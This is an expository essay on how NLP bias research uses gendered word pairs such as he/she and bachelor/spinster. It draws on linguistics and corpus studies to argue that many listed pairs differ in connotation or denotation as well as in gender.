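# Gendered word pairs in language-technology bias research, and why pairs such as bachelor and spinster are not equivalent

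## How lists of gendered word pairs are used to measure bias

A gendered pair is two words that researchers treat as male and female counterparts, such as uncle/aunt, king/queen or he/she. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, use these pairs to test whether a body of text, or a computer model trained on it, links men and women with different things. The two words serve as reference points, and a typical finding is that "nurse" lies closer to "she" than to "he" in a model's internal representation of English.

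Researchers also call gendered pairs base pairs, seed pairs or definitional pairs. A pair list is a fixed list of these pairs, with from a handful to a few hundred entries. "Seed words" is a broader term for any words that researchers choose to represent a concept in a measurement, whether or not the words come in pairs.

### Words as vectors

Most methods that rely on pair lists were developed in research on word embeddings. A word embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a word. A program computes the numbers from a large amount of text, adjusting each word's vector until it helps predict which other words appear nearby. Words that appear in similar contexts therefore end up with similar vectors. The main embedding used in early bias research, a word2vec model trained on Google News, has 300 numbers for each of three million words and phrases.

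The program has no definitions of words, so any patterns in the text, including stereotypes, pass into the vectors. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* that if "mother" and "nurse" often occur together, their vectors tend to become more alike.

The usual way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

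cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the two vectors position by position and adding the results. The bottom is the product of their lengths, so only direction affects the score. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, two at right angles score 0, and two that point in opposite directions score −1. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and each has a length of 5, so they score 24/25, or 0.96. The calculation is the same for vectors of 300 numbers.

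Vectors can also be subtracted, and the difference between two word vectors carries information. In the standard example, subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king". A program can therefore solve "man is to king as woman is to what?" by starting at "king", subtracting "man", adding "woman", and finding the nearest word, which is "queen". The same method solves "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to what?", giving "Japan".

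The method also produces stereotyped analogies. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) reported the one in the title of their paper, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, and another in which father is to doctor as mother is to nurse. Later researchers have disputed whether gender bias produces the programmer example. Much later work nonetheless followed the paper's approach, and its list of word pairs is still the obvious place to start.

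### The ten pairs of 2016

Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted a single direction in the embedding to represent gender, so that they could measure how far any other word lay along it. One pair would have given them a direction, but they used ten, reasoning that the quirks of each would matter less in combination. "Man", for example, can be an exclamation ("oh man!"), a verb ("man the station") or a word for people of either sex, and all of those uses affect its vector.

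The researchers also checked the pairs against human judgement. Online workers in the United States suggested words that are female or male by definition, such as "waitress" and "menswear", and words that are female or male by stereotype, such as "sewing" and "football". The researchers kept the 50 most frequent female and 50 most frequent male suggestions from each collection. They then sorted these words with each pair in turn, calling a word female if it lay closer to the female member of the pair. The table lists all ten pairs and the share of words sorted correctly with each.

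| Pair | Words gendered by definition | Words gendered by stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| he/she | 92% | 89% |
| his/her | 84% | 87% |
| man/woman | 90% | 83% |
| John/Mary | 75% | 87% |
| himself/herself | 93% | 89% |
| son/daughter | 93% | 91% |
| father/mother | 91% | 85% |
| guy/gal | 85% | 85% |
| boy/girl | 90% | 86% |
| male/female | 84% | 75% |

These high figures are good evidence that every pair captures gender, but weaker evidence that a pair captures only gender. A pair whose words also differed in implied age or formality could still separate "waitress" from "menswear".

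To combine the pairs, the researchers computed the ten difference vectors and looked for the direction that accounted for most of the variation among them. One direction, called a gender axis, stood out clearly. They used it to measure how far words that ought to be neutral, including a list of 327 occupations, leaned toward one gender, and to edit the embedding so that those words no longer leaned either way.

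### Four jobs for a pair list

The best-known use of these lists is to build a gender axis, and the simplest version needs only one pair. In their *Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* paper, Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted "she" from "he" and measured where 215 job names fell along the resulting axis. They say other words, such as "man" and "woman", gave similar but noisier results because those words have several meanings. In the longer paper, the occupations furthest towards "she" included homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those furthest towards "he" included maestro, skipper and philosopher. The positions agreed moderately well with how stereotyped the online workers considered each job (a rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement).

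Association tests use the pairs differently. The most common is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published in 2017. *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) describes it as an adaptation of the Implicit Association Test from psychology, in which researchers time how quickly people respond to words. WEAT replaces response times with similarities between embeddings. It compares two sets of words, such as male and female words, against two other sets, such as career and family words. The score moves away from zero if the male words lie closer to the career words than the female words do, and the female words lie closer to the family words. Caliskan and colleagues found this pattern, according to *The Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2020).

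The original career test used first names, such as John, Paul and Mike for men and Amy, Joan and Lisa for women. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) gives a version that uses ordinary words instead, with eight in each set. The male set is "male", "man", "boy", "son", "brother", "he", "him" and "his", and the female set is "female", "woman", "girl", "daughter", "sister", "she", "her" and "hers". The career set includes "salary", "office" and "executive", and the family set includes "home", "wedding" and "cousins".

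The test compares whole sets of words rather than subtracting one word in a pair from the other, such as "sister" from "brother". But the two gender sets are matched word for word so that everything other than gender should balance out between them.

A third use of the lists, which requires no embedding, is to count how often their male and female words occur in a text. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) did this for a 50-million-token sample of the kind of web, news and encyclopedia text used to train large language models (a token is a word or a piece of one). Its score is 0 when the two groups appear equally often and 0.5 when only one appears. The sample scored 0.216, which means that roughly 72 in every hundred gendered words were male. A version that other researchers had rewritten in more neutral language scored 0.145, or about 64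 or 65 in a hundred.

Such counts depend heavily on the most common words. Görge and colleagues added words to their lists in order of frequency and found that the gender score had almost stopped changing by about the thirtieth word. A rare pair therefore makes little difference to these counts, but it contributes a full difference vector when researchers average difference vectors to make an axis.

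The fourth use of these lists is counterfactual data augmentation, in which researchers swap each gendered word in a sentence for its counterpart and either add the new sentence to the data or replace the original with it. Görge and colleagues give the example "He is a software developer", which becomes "She is a software developer". The training text should then show both sexes in the same occupations. Even pronouns do not match one to one, since "her" corresponds to both "his" and "him", so a program has to work out the grammar of the sentence before it can choose. The same list often has more than one use; Görge and colleagues, for example, use theirs to count the imbalance and then to correct it.

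### Pair lists in current research

Word2vec gives each word one fixed vector, whatever sentence it appears in, so researchers call it a static embedding. Static embeddings are no longer the leading technology. Large language models compute a new vector for a word each time it occurs, taking account of the words around it. Researchers have adapted the pair lists made for static embeddings to these newer models with little change.

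In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) built a gender axis from five word pairs (man/woman, him/her, he/she, male/female and boy/girl) in each of 12 language models, ranging from word2vec to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. They then scored 103,428 English words and phrases by cosine similarity to that axis. Terms nearer the male end tended to be more abstract. On a scale from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), the most feminine tenth of the vocabulary averaged 3.42 and the most masculine tenth 2.83. Guilbeault and Desikan cite their own earlier work as showing that the measure matches human judgements and does not depend much on the choice of pairs, but all of the English scores are still based on just ten words.

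Researchers have also used pair lists to study models that process images. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) showed four such models images of workers whose sex was not visible. To examine what the models represented internally, they took the vector for each patch of an image and checked whether its nearest neighbours on a list of 42 gendered words were mostly male or mostly female. For some occupations, including florist and hairdresser, the internal representations leaned female, but the model usually answered "male" when forced to choose. The list has 21 words on each side, nearly all of them in pairs such as mother and father or heroine and hero. "Pregnant" has no male counterpart, but the two sides are equal in number because the male side has both "him" and "his" where the female side has only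 "her".

Regulation is another reason for the continued interest in word lists. Görge and colleagues built their counting and swapping tools partly because the European Union's AI Act requires developers to look for bias against protected groups in their data, and there is little practical guidance on how to do so. Word lists are cheap and easy to inspect, and they work on any text.

### Two genders only

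All of these lists sort people into male and female. Görge and colleagues say they recognise non-binary genders but kept two categories for practicality and for comparison with earlier studies, most of which also used two. Marin-Llobet and colleagues list the binary framework as a limitation of their work.

Restricting the lists to male and female words leaves other people out of the results and also makes the scores ambiguous. A word can fall in the middle of a gender axis because writers use it equally of men and women, because they seldom use it of people at all, or because they use it of people who are neither, and the score is the same in each case. Counting gendered words can also miss people. The neutral rewrite that Görge and colleagues tested replaces "he" and "she" with singular "they", and the count then omits anyone the text calls "they" unless another gendered word refers to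 them. Methods that swap the words in a pair have no third word to substitute. A low bias score from any of these methods therefore reflects the treatment of men and women, and gives little information about how a text or model treats anyone else.

### The assumption that the words differ only in gender

All four uses rest on a premise that Bolukbasi and colleagues state in passing when they describe their pairs as words "whose definitions differ mainly in gender". If this holds, subtracting one word's vector from the other's cancels what the words have in common and leaves gender. Any gap between the two sets in an association test can then be attributed to gender, a count compares words that otherwise mean the same thing, and swapping the words in a sentence changes only the gender of the person described.

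Two paired words are semantically equivalent if they differ only in the gender of the person they refer to. Equivalence depends on both denotation and connotation. A word's denotation is what it refers to, so "aunt" denotes a sister of one's parent or the wife of a parent's sibling. Its connotation is the attitudes and associations it carries beyond that. "Mother" and "mummy" can denote the same woman, but they are not interchangeable in a court judgment.

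The phrase from Bolukbasi and colleagues concerns definitions, but embeddings come from usage. A program that learns a word's vector from the words that appear near it cannot separate what the word denotes from the tone in which people say it, the period in which they said it, or other meanings of the same spelling. All of these affect the vector, so when a researcher subtracts one vector from another, the result includes any mismatch in them as well as the difference in gender.

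Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that their pairs were imperfect. In what they call a caricature, "grandmother" is "wise" plus "gal" and "grandfather" is "wise" plus "guy", so the difference between the two words is exactly the difference between "gal" and "guy". They say real pairs do not behave like this, because different pairs carry different biases, some words have extra senses (one can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" it), and any finite sample of text adds noise. To reduce these problems, they combined ten pairs. This is sensible if the unwanted differences are unrelated to each other, because they will then tend to cancel. But if the female words in a list tend to differ from the male words in the same unwanted way, adding more such pairs will not remove the difference.

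Görge and colleagues set out unusually explicit criteria for their word lists, and they mostly judge words one at a time. Each word should be unambiguous, free of stereotyped associations and correctly spelled, among other things. They also recommend including a word's counterpart in the other category, as with bride and groom, but none of the criteria requires the two words to match in tone.

The premise is at least plausible for he/she or son/daughter, but much less so for some other pairs in published lists. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) prints the hand-picked pairs used for swapping words in its sentences, including bachelor/spinster, uncle/aunt, king/queen and he/she. Bachelor and spinster do match in their literal meanings, an unmarried man and an unmarried woman. A program working from that list will turn "he is a bachelor" into "she is a spinster" and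 treat this as the same kind of change as turning "uncle" into "aunt".

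## The linguistic argument that bachelor and spinster differ in more than gender

Linguists were using bachelor and spinster as an example of a mismatched pair decades before programmers began swapping one for the other. The best-known discussion is in Robin Lakoff's *Language and woman's place*, which appeared as an article in 1973 and as a book in 1975. Lakoff accepted that the two words have parallel denotations, like bull and cow, but argued that bachelor is neutral at worst and often a compliment, while spinster usually disparages the woman as prissy or fussy.

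Being unmarried sounds like freedom in a man but failure in a woman, a difference Lakoff traced to the assumption that men do the choosing. A bachelor is assumed to be free to marry or not as he likes, and to have escaped the women who pursued him if he is still single. A spinster is assumed to be a woman who "has had her chance, and been passed by".

Her clearest evidence comes from metaphor. "John is a regular bachelor" can describe a married man who has affairs, and "Mary is a regular spinster" can describe a married woman who is cold and prim. Since both people are married, the sentences must rely on the words' connotations rather than their literal definitions. Those connotations are sexual freedom for "bachelor" and celibacy for "spinster".

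Lakoff found similar differences in other pairs. English speakers say "Mary is John's widow" but not "John is Mary's widower". "Master" and "mistress" both once meant a person with power over another, but a master is now someone with great skill and a mistress is a man's lover. She concluded that English speakers tend to define men by what they do and women by the men they are attached to.

Lakoff's examples are one linguist's judgements about American English in the early 1970s. She worked mainly by introspection, examining her own speech and her acquaintances', and called the paper "a goad to further research". She also remarked that people no longer used *spinster* much. Her examples are still useful because any fluent speaker can try them.

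### Swapping one word for the other

Two semantically equivalent words should be interchangeable in any sentence, with names and pronouns adjusted as needed. Lakoff's most famous example applies this test with the word "eligible". "Mary hopes to meet an eligible bachelor" is ordinary English, but "Fred hopes to meet an eligible spinster" sounds like a joke, because "eligible" describes a desirable match and "spinster" suggests a woman nobody wanted.

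The two words also differ in the ages they apply to. According to Lakoff, a man is a bachelor as soon as he is old enough to marry, but a woman of 20 is not yet a spinster because she may still find a husband. Lakoff discussed this under connotation, though it looks more like a difference in denotation, since it changes which people the word can refer to. Vâlcea (2017), in *Diachronic gender demeaning of women naming*, quotes an etymological dictionary that defines a spinster as a woman "still unmarried and beyond the usual age for it".

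Adding "by choice" affects the two words differently. A listener learns little from "he is a bachelor by choice", whereas "she is a spinster by choice" corrects a possible assumption that men passed her over. The second sentence is not a contradiction, as "she is a married spinster" would be if meant literally. That a speaker can cancel the assumption in this way is good evidence that it comes from a connotation of "spinster" and not from the definition.

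The university degree is a simpler case, because this sense of "bachelor" has nothing to do with marriage. Women also earn bachelor's degrees, but a program that swaps gendered words will change the phrase to the nonexistent "spinster's degree" unless its programmer has made an exception.

In marriage registers, however, the two words matched well. Registrars in England and Wales used "bachelor" for a groom who had never married and "spinster" for a bride who had never married, whatever her age. On 21 December 2005, "single" replaced both words. World Wide Words' *Spinster* explains that the Civil Partnership Act was about to create a ceremony for same-sex couples, and the Registrar General's office thought the old labels did not suit them. The change was apparently not a response to the insulting overtones of "spinster".

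### How spinster became an insult

"Spinster" originally meant a woman who spun thread. The ending "-ster" once marked a woman's occupation, as in "brewster", a woman who brewed ale. According to World Wide Words, "spinster" appears in William Langland's poem *Piers Plowman* in 1362, and so many brides later gave spinning as their occupation that clerks began to use the word for any unmarried woman. In 1656 the lexicographer Thomas Blount recorded it as the legal term for all unmarried women below a certain rank.

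The label was useful because documents had to make clear whether a woman was married. Unmarried women, unlike married women, could own property and bring lawsuits. Campop (2025), a group of population historians at Cambridge, says that in the 17th century "spinster" replaced "singlewoman", "maiden" and "maid" as the main term for a woman who had never married. The historian Amy Froide reports in The Conversation's *Spinster, old maid or self-partnered* that 34.2% of women over 18 in Southampton were single in 1698, not counting widows.

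Sources disagree about when "spinster" turned negative. Campop puts the change at the end of the 17th century, when people in England were worried about low marriage rates and the phrase "old maid" came into use. Smithsonian Magazine's *‘Spinster’ and ‘Bachelor’ Were, Until 2005, Official Terms for Single People* cites the writer Naomi Braun Rosenthal, who says "spinster" did not become a synonym for "old maid" until the 18th century. Whichever date is right, the word had both a neutral legal use and an insulting everyday use for at least two hundred years. Its connotation therefore depends on the kind of text, and a program trained on parish registers would probably learn different associations for it than one trained on novels.

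The meaning of *bachelor* also changed, mostly for the better. In *Frames for the Semantics of Bachelor*, Persson starts with the sense of a young knight who had too few followers to carry his own banner. Later the word also meant a junior member of a guild, a holder of the lowest university degree, an unmarried man, a young male seal kept away from the breeding grounds, and a small size of roofing slate. Persson argues that all these senses share the idea of being below the top level. In 1632 the playwright Ben Jonson applied the word to a woman.

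Persson says that people once regarded both bachelors and spinsters as failures. The carefree bachelor with many girlfriends is a newer stereotype, and Persson thinks it has widened the gap between the words. The mismatch that Lakoff noticed is thus partly due to the improved reputation of bachelors, as well as to the word "spinster" becoming more negative.

### Schulz on why words for women turn negative

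Linguists call it pejoration when a word's meaning becomes more negative. In her 1975 essay "The Semantic Derogation of Woman", Muriel Schulz argued that spinster's history is typical of English words for women. She described a pattern in which a neutral or even flattering word becomes slightly disparaging, then abusive, and often ends as a sexual insult. Schulz believed this had happened at some time to "virtually every originally neutral word for women", but mostly not to the corresponding words for men.

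Her evidence included roughly a thousand sexually derogatory words and phrases for women. She also pointed out that one slang dictionary has over 500 synonyms for "prostitute" but only 65 for "whoremonger", a man who pays for sex. hellog's *女性を表わす語の意味の悪化 (1)* (2014), a post on a Japanese blog about the history of English, lists 99 words from her essay. They include spinster, minx and governess, but also mother, daughter, girl and female, which appear in four of the ten pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues used to build their gender axis.

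That overlap is less damaging than it may seem, because the blog's list includes any word that was derogatory in at least one period, and many of those uses have died out. The list includes "aunt" and "niece", for example, which few speakers today would consider insulting. Schulz's history gives researchers a reason to check the female word in a pair, particularly in old texts, but it does not show what that word suggests now.

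*Revered and reviled*, by Levshina, Koptjevskaja-Tamm and Östling, summarises three causes of pejoration that Schulz considered. The first is contamination by an associated idea. Schulz thought men tend to think of women in sexual terms, so any word for a woman can acquire a sexual suggestion. The second is euphemism. Speakers keep needing polite substitutes for "prostitute", and each soon becomes impolite. Schulz gave most weight to the third, prejudice against women. According to hellog's *女性を表わす語の意味の悪化 (2)* (2014), she traced this prejudice to men's fear of women, and that fear to worries about sexual inadequacy.

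The pattern is better supported than this explanation. Some words for men have also become negative. For example, "knave" meant a boy in Old English and came to mean a dishonest man. Levshina and colleagues cite earlier research in which words for men more often improved in meaning. But their own analysis of English, Chinese and Russian texts did not find significantly more negative sentiment towards women, so general hostility is unlikely to be the only cause. Schulz's counts show that English has many insults for women, but not how often a neutral word for a woman becomes an insult.

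### Is the Pope a bachelor?

Some linguists doubt that bachelor means "unmarried man", a definition the argument so far has mostly relied on.

One traditional way to describe a word's meaning is as a set of features. Winograd, in *On primitives, prototypes, and other semantic anomalies*, gives HUMAN, MALE and UNMARRIED as an analysis of one sense of bachelor, and Evans and Green (2006) describe a version that also includes ADULT. Changing MALE to FEMALE gives spinster. If this analysis is right, the two words differ only in gender, which is what researchers hope to isolate when they subtract one word vector from the other.

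The Pope is human, male, adult and unmarried, but hardly anyone would call him a bachelor. This puzzle is closely associated with the linguist Charles Fillmore, who proposed in *An alternative to checklist theories of meaning* (1975) that people understand words through prototypes and frames instead of ticking off features. A frame is, roughly, the set of word choices that goes with a typical scene. For bachelor, the scene is a society in which men are expected to marry at about a certain age. A celibate priest is outside that scene, so the word does not suit him even though he has all four features.

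Bachelor and spinster both assume a society that expects people to marry, so spinster fits a nun as poorly as bachelor fits a monk. That shared assumption does not make the words unequal. If Lakoff is right, they differ in more than gender because people typically imagine the man as deciding whether to marry and the woman as waiting to be asked.

Frames also help explain how two words can describe the same facts and still differ. The UC San Diego lecture slides *frame semantics* give the example "He's not stingy; he's thrifty!" The speaker agrees about how much the man spends and disputes only how to regard it. A woman who calls herself a "bachelor girl" and not a spinster makes the same kind of correction.

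Persson, whose method builds partly on Fillmore's, argues that a connotation can become a new sense of a word. Persson's example is "gay", which acquired its present meaning through an association with pleasure and dissipation. The age restriction in "spinster" may have begun the same way, as an assumption about unmarried women that later became part of the definition.

### Other candidates for bachelor's counterpart

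A researcher might look for a better match for "bachelor" than "spinster". One pair list on Hugging Face, a website where developers share data and models, contains both bachelor/spinster and bachelor/maiden. The two female words cannot both be equivalent to "bachelor", since a maiden is young and a spinster, in everyday use, is not. "Maiden" also suggests virginity, which "bachelor" does not, and it now sounds archaic.

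According to Vâlcea, "bachelorette", an obvious alternative to spinster, dates to the 19th century, but speakers still preferred spinster. Persson thinks the problem is the ending, because it makes a single woman sound like a smaller version of a single man, and quotes a British woman who would "much rather be called spinster than bachelorette". In North America the word now often brings to mind a party for a woman about to marry. "Bachelor girl" was an attempt to give women the favourable associations of bachelor, but Lakoff had never heard anyone say it unselfconsciously.

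Bachelor covers a wider range of ages than any of these words. In *old maid*, an entry in a guide to fair language, the Women's Media Center asks why women went from bachelor girl to spinster to old maid while men of all ages were simply bachelors. A researcher who needs one female word has to decide which part of bachelor's age range to match.

The choice of counterparts can determine the result. Batliner (1981), writing about German, objected to the standard comparison of *Junggeselle* (bachelor) with *alte Jungfer* (old maid) because nobody had given a reason for choosing it over *Hagestolz*, an unflattering word for a confirmed old bachelor, and *Junggesellin*, a neutral word for a single woman. The second pair would give a very different picture. Batliner was objecting to the use of such pairs as proof that a language is sexist, but the objection applies equally to pair lists, where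 someone has to choose the counterparts before any measurement begins.

### Kinds of mismatch in a published list

Bachelor and spinster combine several problems that occur separately in other pairs. The table sorts some examples from the Hugging Face list by the kind of mismatch.

| Kind of mismatch | Examples | Where the words differ |
|---|---|---|
| Insult or sexual meaning | stud/minx, dude/chick | Mainly connotation |
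| Rank | governors/governesses | Denotation |
| Different job or object | tailor/seamstress, brideprice/dowry, andrology/obstetrics | Denotation |
| Extra senses | bachelor/spinster | Denotation |
| Male form used for everyone | actor/actress, hosts/hostesses | Denotation |
| Plain error | cialis/viagra | The words are not counterparts |

Stud/minx is the closest of these to Lakoff's examples. When a newspaper writer proposed "stud" as the male equivalent of "mistress", she noted in reply that "He's a real stud!" works as an exclamation. "Minx" describes a flirtatious or cunning woman, so the two words differ somewhat in definition as well as in tone. "Dude" and "chick" are both slang, but "dude" is a friendly way to address someone and "chick" is belittling. Even bull/cow, Lakoff's model of a parallel pair, is not reliably parallel when the words refer to people. The pair is on the Hugging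 Face list, and "cow" is among the 99 words from Schulz's essay.

The word "governess," by contrast, is not an insult. Vâlcea explains that it once meant a female ruler and later came to mean a woman who teaches a family's children, while "governor" still meant someone who governs. Replacing "governors" with "governesses" in "the governors approved the budget" now changes the people's job and authority as well as their gender.

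Other pairs clearly name different jobs or things. A tailor makes and fits clothes, while a seamstress sews them, and a woman can be a tailor. Brideprice is wealth that a groom or his family gives to the bride's family, whereas a dowry is wealth that the bride's family provides, so swapping the words changes who pays. Andrology deals with men's reproductive health, so gynaecology would have been a closer match than obstetrics, which deals with pregnancy and childbirth. The list also pairs "priest" with "nun", although a nun's male counterpart is a monk.

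Either word in a pair can have extra senses. The list pairs "grooms" with "brides", but a groom is also a person who looks after horses, and "to groom" a horse is to brush it. These extra senses matter in a static embedding because all of a word's senses share one vector, whereas in conversation the context makes the intended sense clear.

In *Words and women*, a book that Jones (2021) discusses in a paper of the same name, Casey Miller and Kate Swift describe the contrast between "actor" and "actress" as one between "the standard and a deviation". "Actress" refers only to women, but many people use "actor" for both women and men, and it can also refer to the profession in general. A program that counts every "actor" as male will count some women as men.

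It takes no linguistic theory to see that cialis/viagra is not a gendered pair, because both are brand names of drugs for erectile dysfunction. The list also has spelling mistakes, including "godesses" for "goddesses". Errors like these are easy to remove once someone reads the list, but mismatches of connotation are harder to deal with because the paired words look equivalent in a dictionary.

### The case for calling the pair equivalent

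One can accept most of Lakoff's examples and still say that bachelor and spinster differ only in gender. Evans and Green describe a "dictionary view" of meaning, in which a word's core meaning is the information in its definition. Supporters of this view can say that spinster means an unmarried woman, as the marriage registers show, and that its unpleasant associations come from what people think of unmarried women.

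Lakoff's own discussion of euphemism gives this position some support. She observed that when people rename something that makes them uncomfortable, the new name soon acquires the same associations because their attitude has not changed. She regarded offensive words as a symptom of a problem, not the problem itself. If she was right, replacing spinster with a kinder word would help only until that word acquired the same associations.

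Some women have also reclaimed spinster. Hollandbeck (2022), in *In a Word*, sees signs of a comeback and says that many modern spinsters embrace the name. Persson had earlier noticed single career women in the United States using it approvingly among themselves, and wondered whether bachelor and spinster might one day match again. Women can use spinster proudly without changing its definition, which suggests that the negativity is separable from the meaning. But much of the force of reclaiming a word comes from the insult, so reclamation is also evidence that people still consider spinster insulting.

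A bias researcher could argue that if spinster sounds worse than bachelor because people think less of unmarried women, the difference is itself gender bias, and leaving the pair out would hide it. This is a good reason to include both words in a study of attitudes to single people, but not to use spinster to represent women in general, because attitudes to unmarried women would then become part of the standard for measuring other words.

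The choice of view makes little difference for many of the pairs in the table. Governors/governesses and brideprice/dowry are not equivalent even by their dictionary definitions. The views conflict on bachelor/spinster. A researcher who takes the dictionary view can call the pair equivalent in the marital sense, provided that spinster has no age limit, and can check other pairs by looking them up. On Lakoff's view the pair is not equivalent, and checking any pair requires finding out how people use the words in the kind of text under study. Her approach is the better guide for word embeddings because they reflect usage, including unkind uses of spinster.

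## What corpora show about how paired words are used

Lakoff judged bachelor and spinster by intuition. Linguists can check such judgements against a corpus, a large collection of texts that a computer can search. They usually look at a word's collocates, the words that appear near it more often than chance would predict. If two paired words are equivalent in meaning, their collocates should be much the same, apart from obviously gendered ones such as "bearded" and "pregnant".

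### The adjectives that go with spinster

In a 2000 textbook, the linguist Romaine examined the adjectives that come before *spinster* in the British National Corpus, a collection of 100 million words of British English, mostly from 1975 to 1993. These adjectives are usually negative, according to Pearce (2008) in *Investigating the collocational behaviour of MAN and WOMAN in the BNC*. Romaine's examples include gossipy, nervy, jealous, frustrated, repressed, lonely, prim, cold-hearted and despised. They match the stereotype Lakoff described 25 years earlier without using a corpus.

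In a larger corpus of 3.2 billion words of English from many countries, "eligible" was typical of "bachelor" and "frustrated" was typical of "spinster". Each adjective was rare or absent with the other noun.

The phrase "eligible spinster", which Lakoff expected her readers to find funny, is rare but does occur. Merriam-Webster's *Words to Describe spinsters*, a list compiled automatically from published text, includes "eligible", as well as "happy" and "charming". The companion list for the singular, *Words to Describe spinster*, includes "embittered", "withered" and "sour", but also "respectable", "wealthy", "clever" and "beautiful". The lists show that writers have used positive adjectives with "spinster", but not how often, because neither gives frequencies. Both may also reflect old usage.

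Both lists also include many words for age, such as "elderly", "aged", "ancient" and "venerable", which supports Lakoff's point about age. "Young" and "marriageable" appear only in the plural list, perhaps because some texts use the word in its legal sense.

The evidence about spinster is better than the evidence about bachelor. Romaine's published examples describe spinsters, and a full comparison would need the same list for bachelors, which would presumably include some lonely and eccentric men. A collocate alone also cannot show whether the negative meaning comes from the word itself or from the writer's opinion of a particular woman. This distinction does not matter for a word embedding, because it reflects both.

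### Man and woman

Few people would call "woman" an insult, so man/woman is a useful comparison. Pearce studied both words in the British National Corpus with Sketch Engine, a program that sorts a word's collocates by grammar, listing separately the adjectives that describe a noun, the verbs it is the subject of and the verbs it is the object of.

The program's scores start from mutual information, a measure that compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

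MI(x, y) = log₂( N × f(x, y) / (f(x) × f(y)) )

Here f(x, y) is the number of times the two words occur together in a given grammatical relation, f(x) and f(y) are their separate counts, and N is the total number of examples of that relation. Suppose a corpus has a million adjective–noun combinations, of which 1,000 contain a certain adjective and 2,000 contain a certain noun. The two would be expected to occur together twice by chance. If they occur together 16 times, eight times the expected number, the score is 3. A score of 0 means that they occur together as often as expected by chance.

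Mutual information exaggerates the strength of rare combinations. The strongest collocates of "man" by this measure alone include "odd-job", "bobsleigh" and "Piltdown". Sketch Engine therefore multiplies the score by the logarithm of the frequency, which brings more ordinary words such as "young" and "old" to the top.

Pearce found large differences in how men and women are described. In the corpus, men climb, conquer and attack, and the police arrest them. Women weep and scream, and are more often the object of "rape". Writers also mention women's marital status far more often. "Married" describes women 657 times and men 289 times, even though "man" or "men" occurs 94,777 times and "woman" or "women" only 60,237 times. Relative to those totals, "married" is about three and a half times as common with women. "Unmarried", "single", "widowed" and "childless" are also more common with women.

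Both "man" and "woman" collocate with positive and negative adjectives, so this does not mean that "woman" is the more negative word. "Man" collocates with kind, wise and clever, but also with cruel, evil and violent. Fewer personality adjectives lean towards "woman", and they include hysterical, neurotic and silly, but also resourceful and spirited.

Romaine claimed that words with negative overtones are more common with woman and girl than with man and boy. In a three-million-word part of the corpus, she counted 14 cases of "hysterical" with woman and none with man, while "honest" occurred 11 times with woman and 68 times with man. Levshina and colleagues call this "a bit of cherry-picking", since other adjectives in Pearce's results show the opposite pattern.

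Raw counts can also mislead when one word in a pair is more common than the other. Romaine found "intelligent" 17 times with "woman" and 44 times with "man", or 2.6 times as often. But the singular "man" is also 2.6 times as common as "woman" in the whole corpus. If the smaller sample has the same proportions, "intelligent" occurs with both words at about the same rate. The gap for "honest" is too large to explain in this way.

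Pearce also cautions that the man/woman results depend on the kind of text. Fiction makes up 16% of the corpus but contains 61% of the cases in which an adjective such as "hysterical" or "distraught" describes a woman. Adjectives of social class, such as "working-class", describe women 19 times per million words in social science but only twice per million in the corpus as a whole. He adds that the tool he used was designed to find contrasts, which makes it easy to overlook what the two words have in common.

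Reading examples by hand avoids some of these problems but depends on the reader's judgement. Gesuato, in *The company women and men keep*, took 100 examples each of "woman", "man", "girl" and "boy" from another corpus and concluded that descriptions of women were more often negative. The descriptions of women that Gesuato classed as negative or demeaning include "liberated", "divorced" and "cleaning woman", all of which another reader might well have called neutral.

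### Scoring every adjective

Researchers can avoid choosing examples by counting every adjective and scoring them with a program. Hoyle, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues (2019) did this in *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling*, using 3.5 million digitised books containing 11 billion words. Another program had already analysed the grammar of the sentences, so they knew which adjective described which noun. They used he/she and 22 pairs of nouns, including king/queen, waiter/waitress and wizard/witch but not bachelor/spinster.

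Their statistical model treats each noun as a combination of three features, namely a genderless stem, a gender and a number. "Stewardesses" becomes *steward* plus female plus plural. The chance that an adjective describes a noun then depends on how common the adjective is in general and on an adjustment for each feature:

p(adjective | noun, sentiment) ∝ exp( m + f · η )

In this formula, m is the adjective's background level, f shows which features the noun has, and η is how much each feature raises the adjective's chances when the adjective carries a given sentiment. All the pairs share the same adjustment for "female", so ranking adjectives by it gives the ones most typical of women in general, rather than of queens or waitresses.

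Hoyle and colleagues found that the positive adjectives most typical of women, such as beautiful and fertile, tended to concern their bodies, while those most typical of men, such as faithful and brave, tended to concern behaviour. They found no significant difference in how often the typical adjectives were positive or negative, but those for men were significantly more often neutral.

"Unmarried" and "widowed" both rank among the negative adjectives most typical of descriptions of women, which fits the stereotype of the spinster. However, the model that produced the ranking classifies words as negative partly by using a sentiment dictionary that applies to both sexes. The ranking is therefore better evidence that writers mention that women are unmarried than that they disapprove of it.

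The model also contains the assumption that pair lists depend on, since it treats a witch as a female wizard and a dame as a female knight.

### Change over two centuries

Schulz's theory that words for women tend to turn negative is about change over time, so testing it requires data from different periods. In *A computational evaluation of gender asymmetry in semantic change*, Schnell and Xu (2021) compared the same words at different dates. They took singular English nouns from a list of pairs that Zhao and colleagues published in 2018, such as actor/actress, heir/heiress and rooster/hen. They used Google Books counts for each decade from 1800 to 2000 and required a word to occur at least 500 times in a decade.

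They scored each word by how strongly it was associated with two sets of seed words, one positive (such as "good") and one negative (such as "bad"):

SO-PPMI(word) = Σ PPMI(word, p) − Σ PPMI(word, n)

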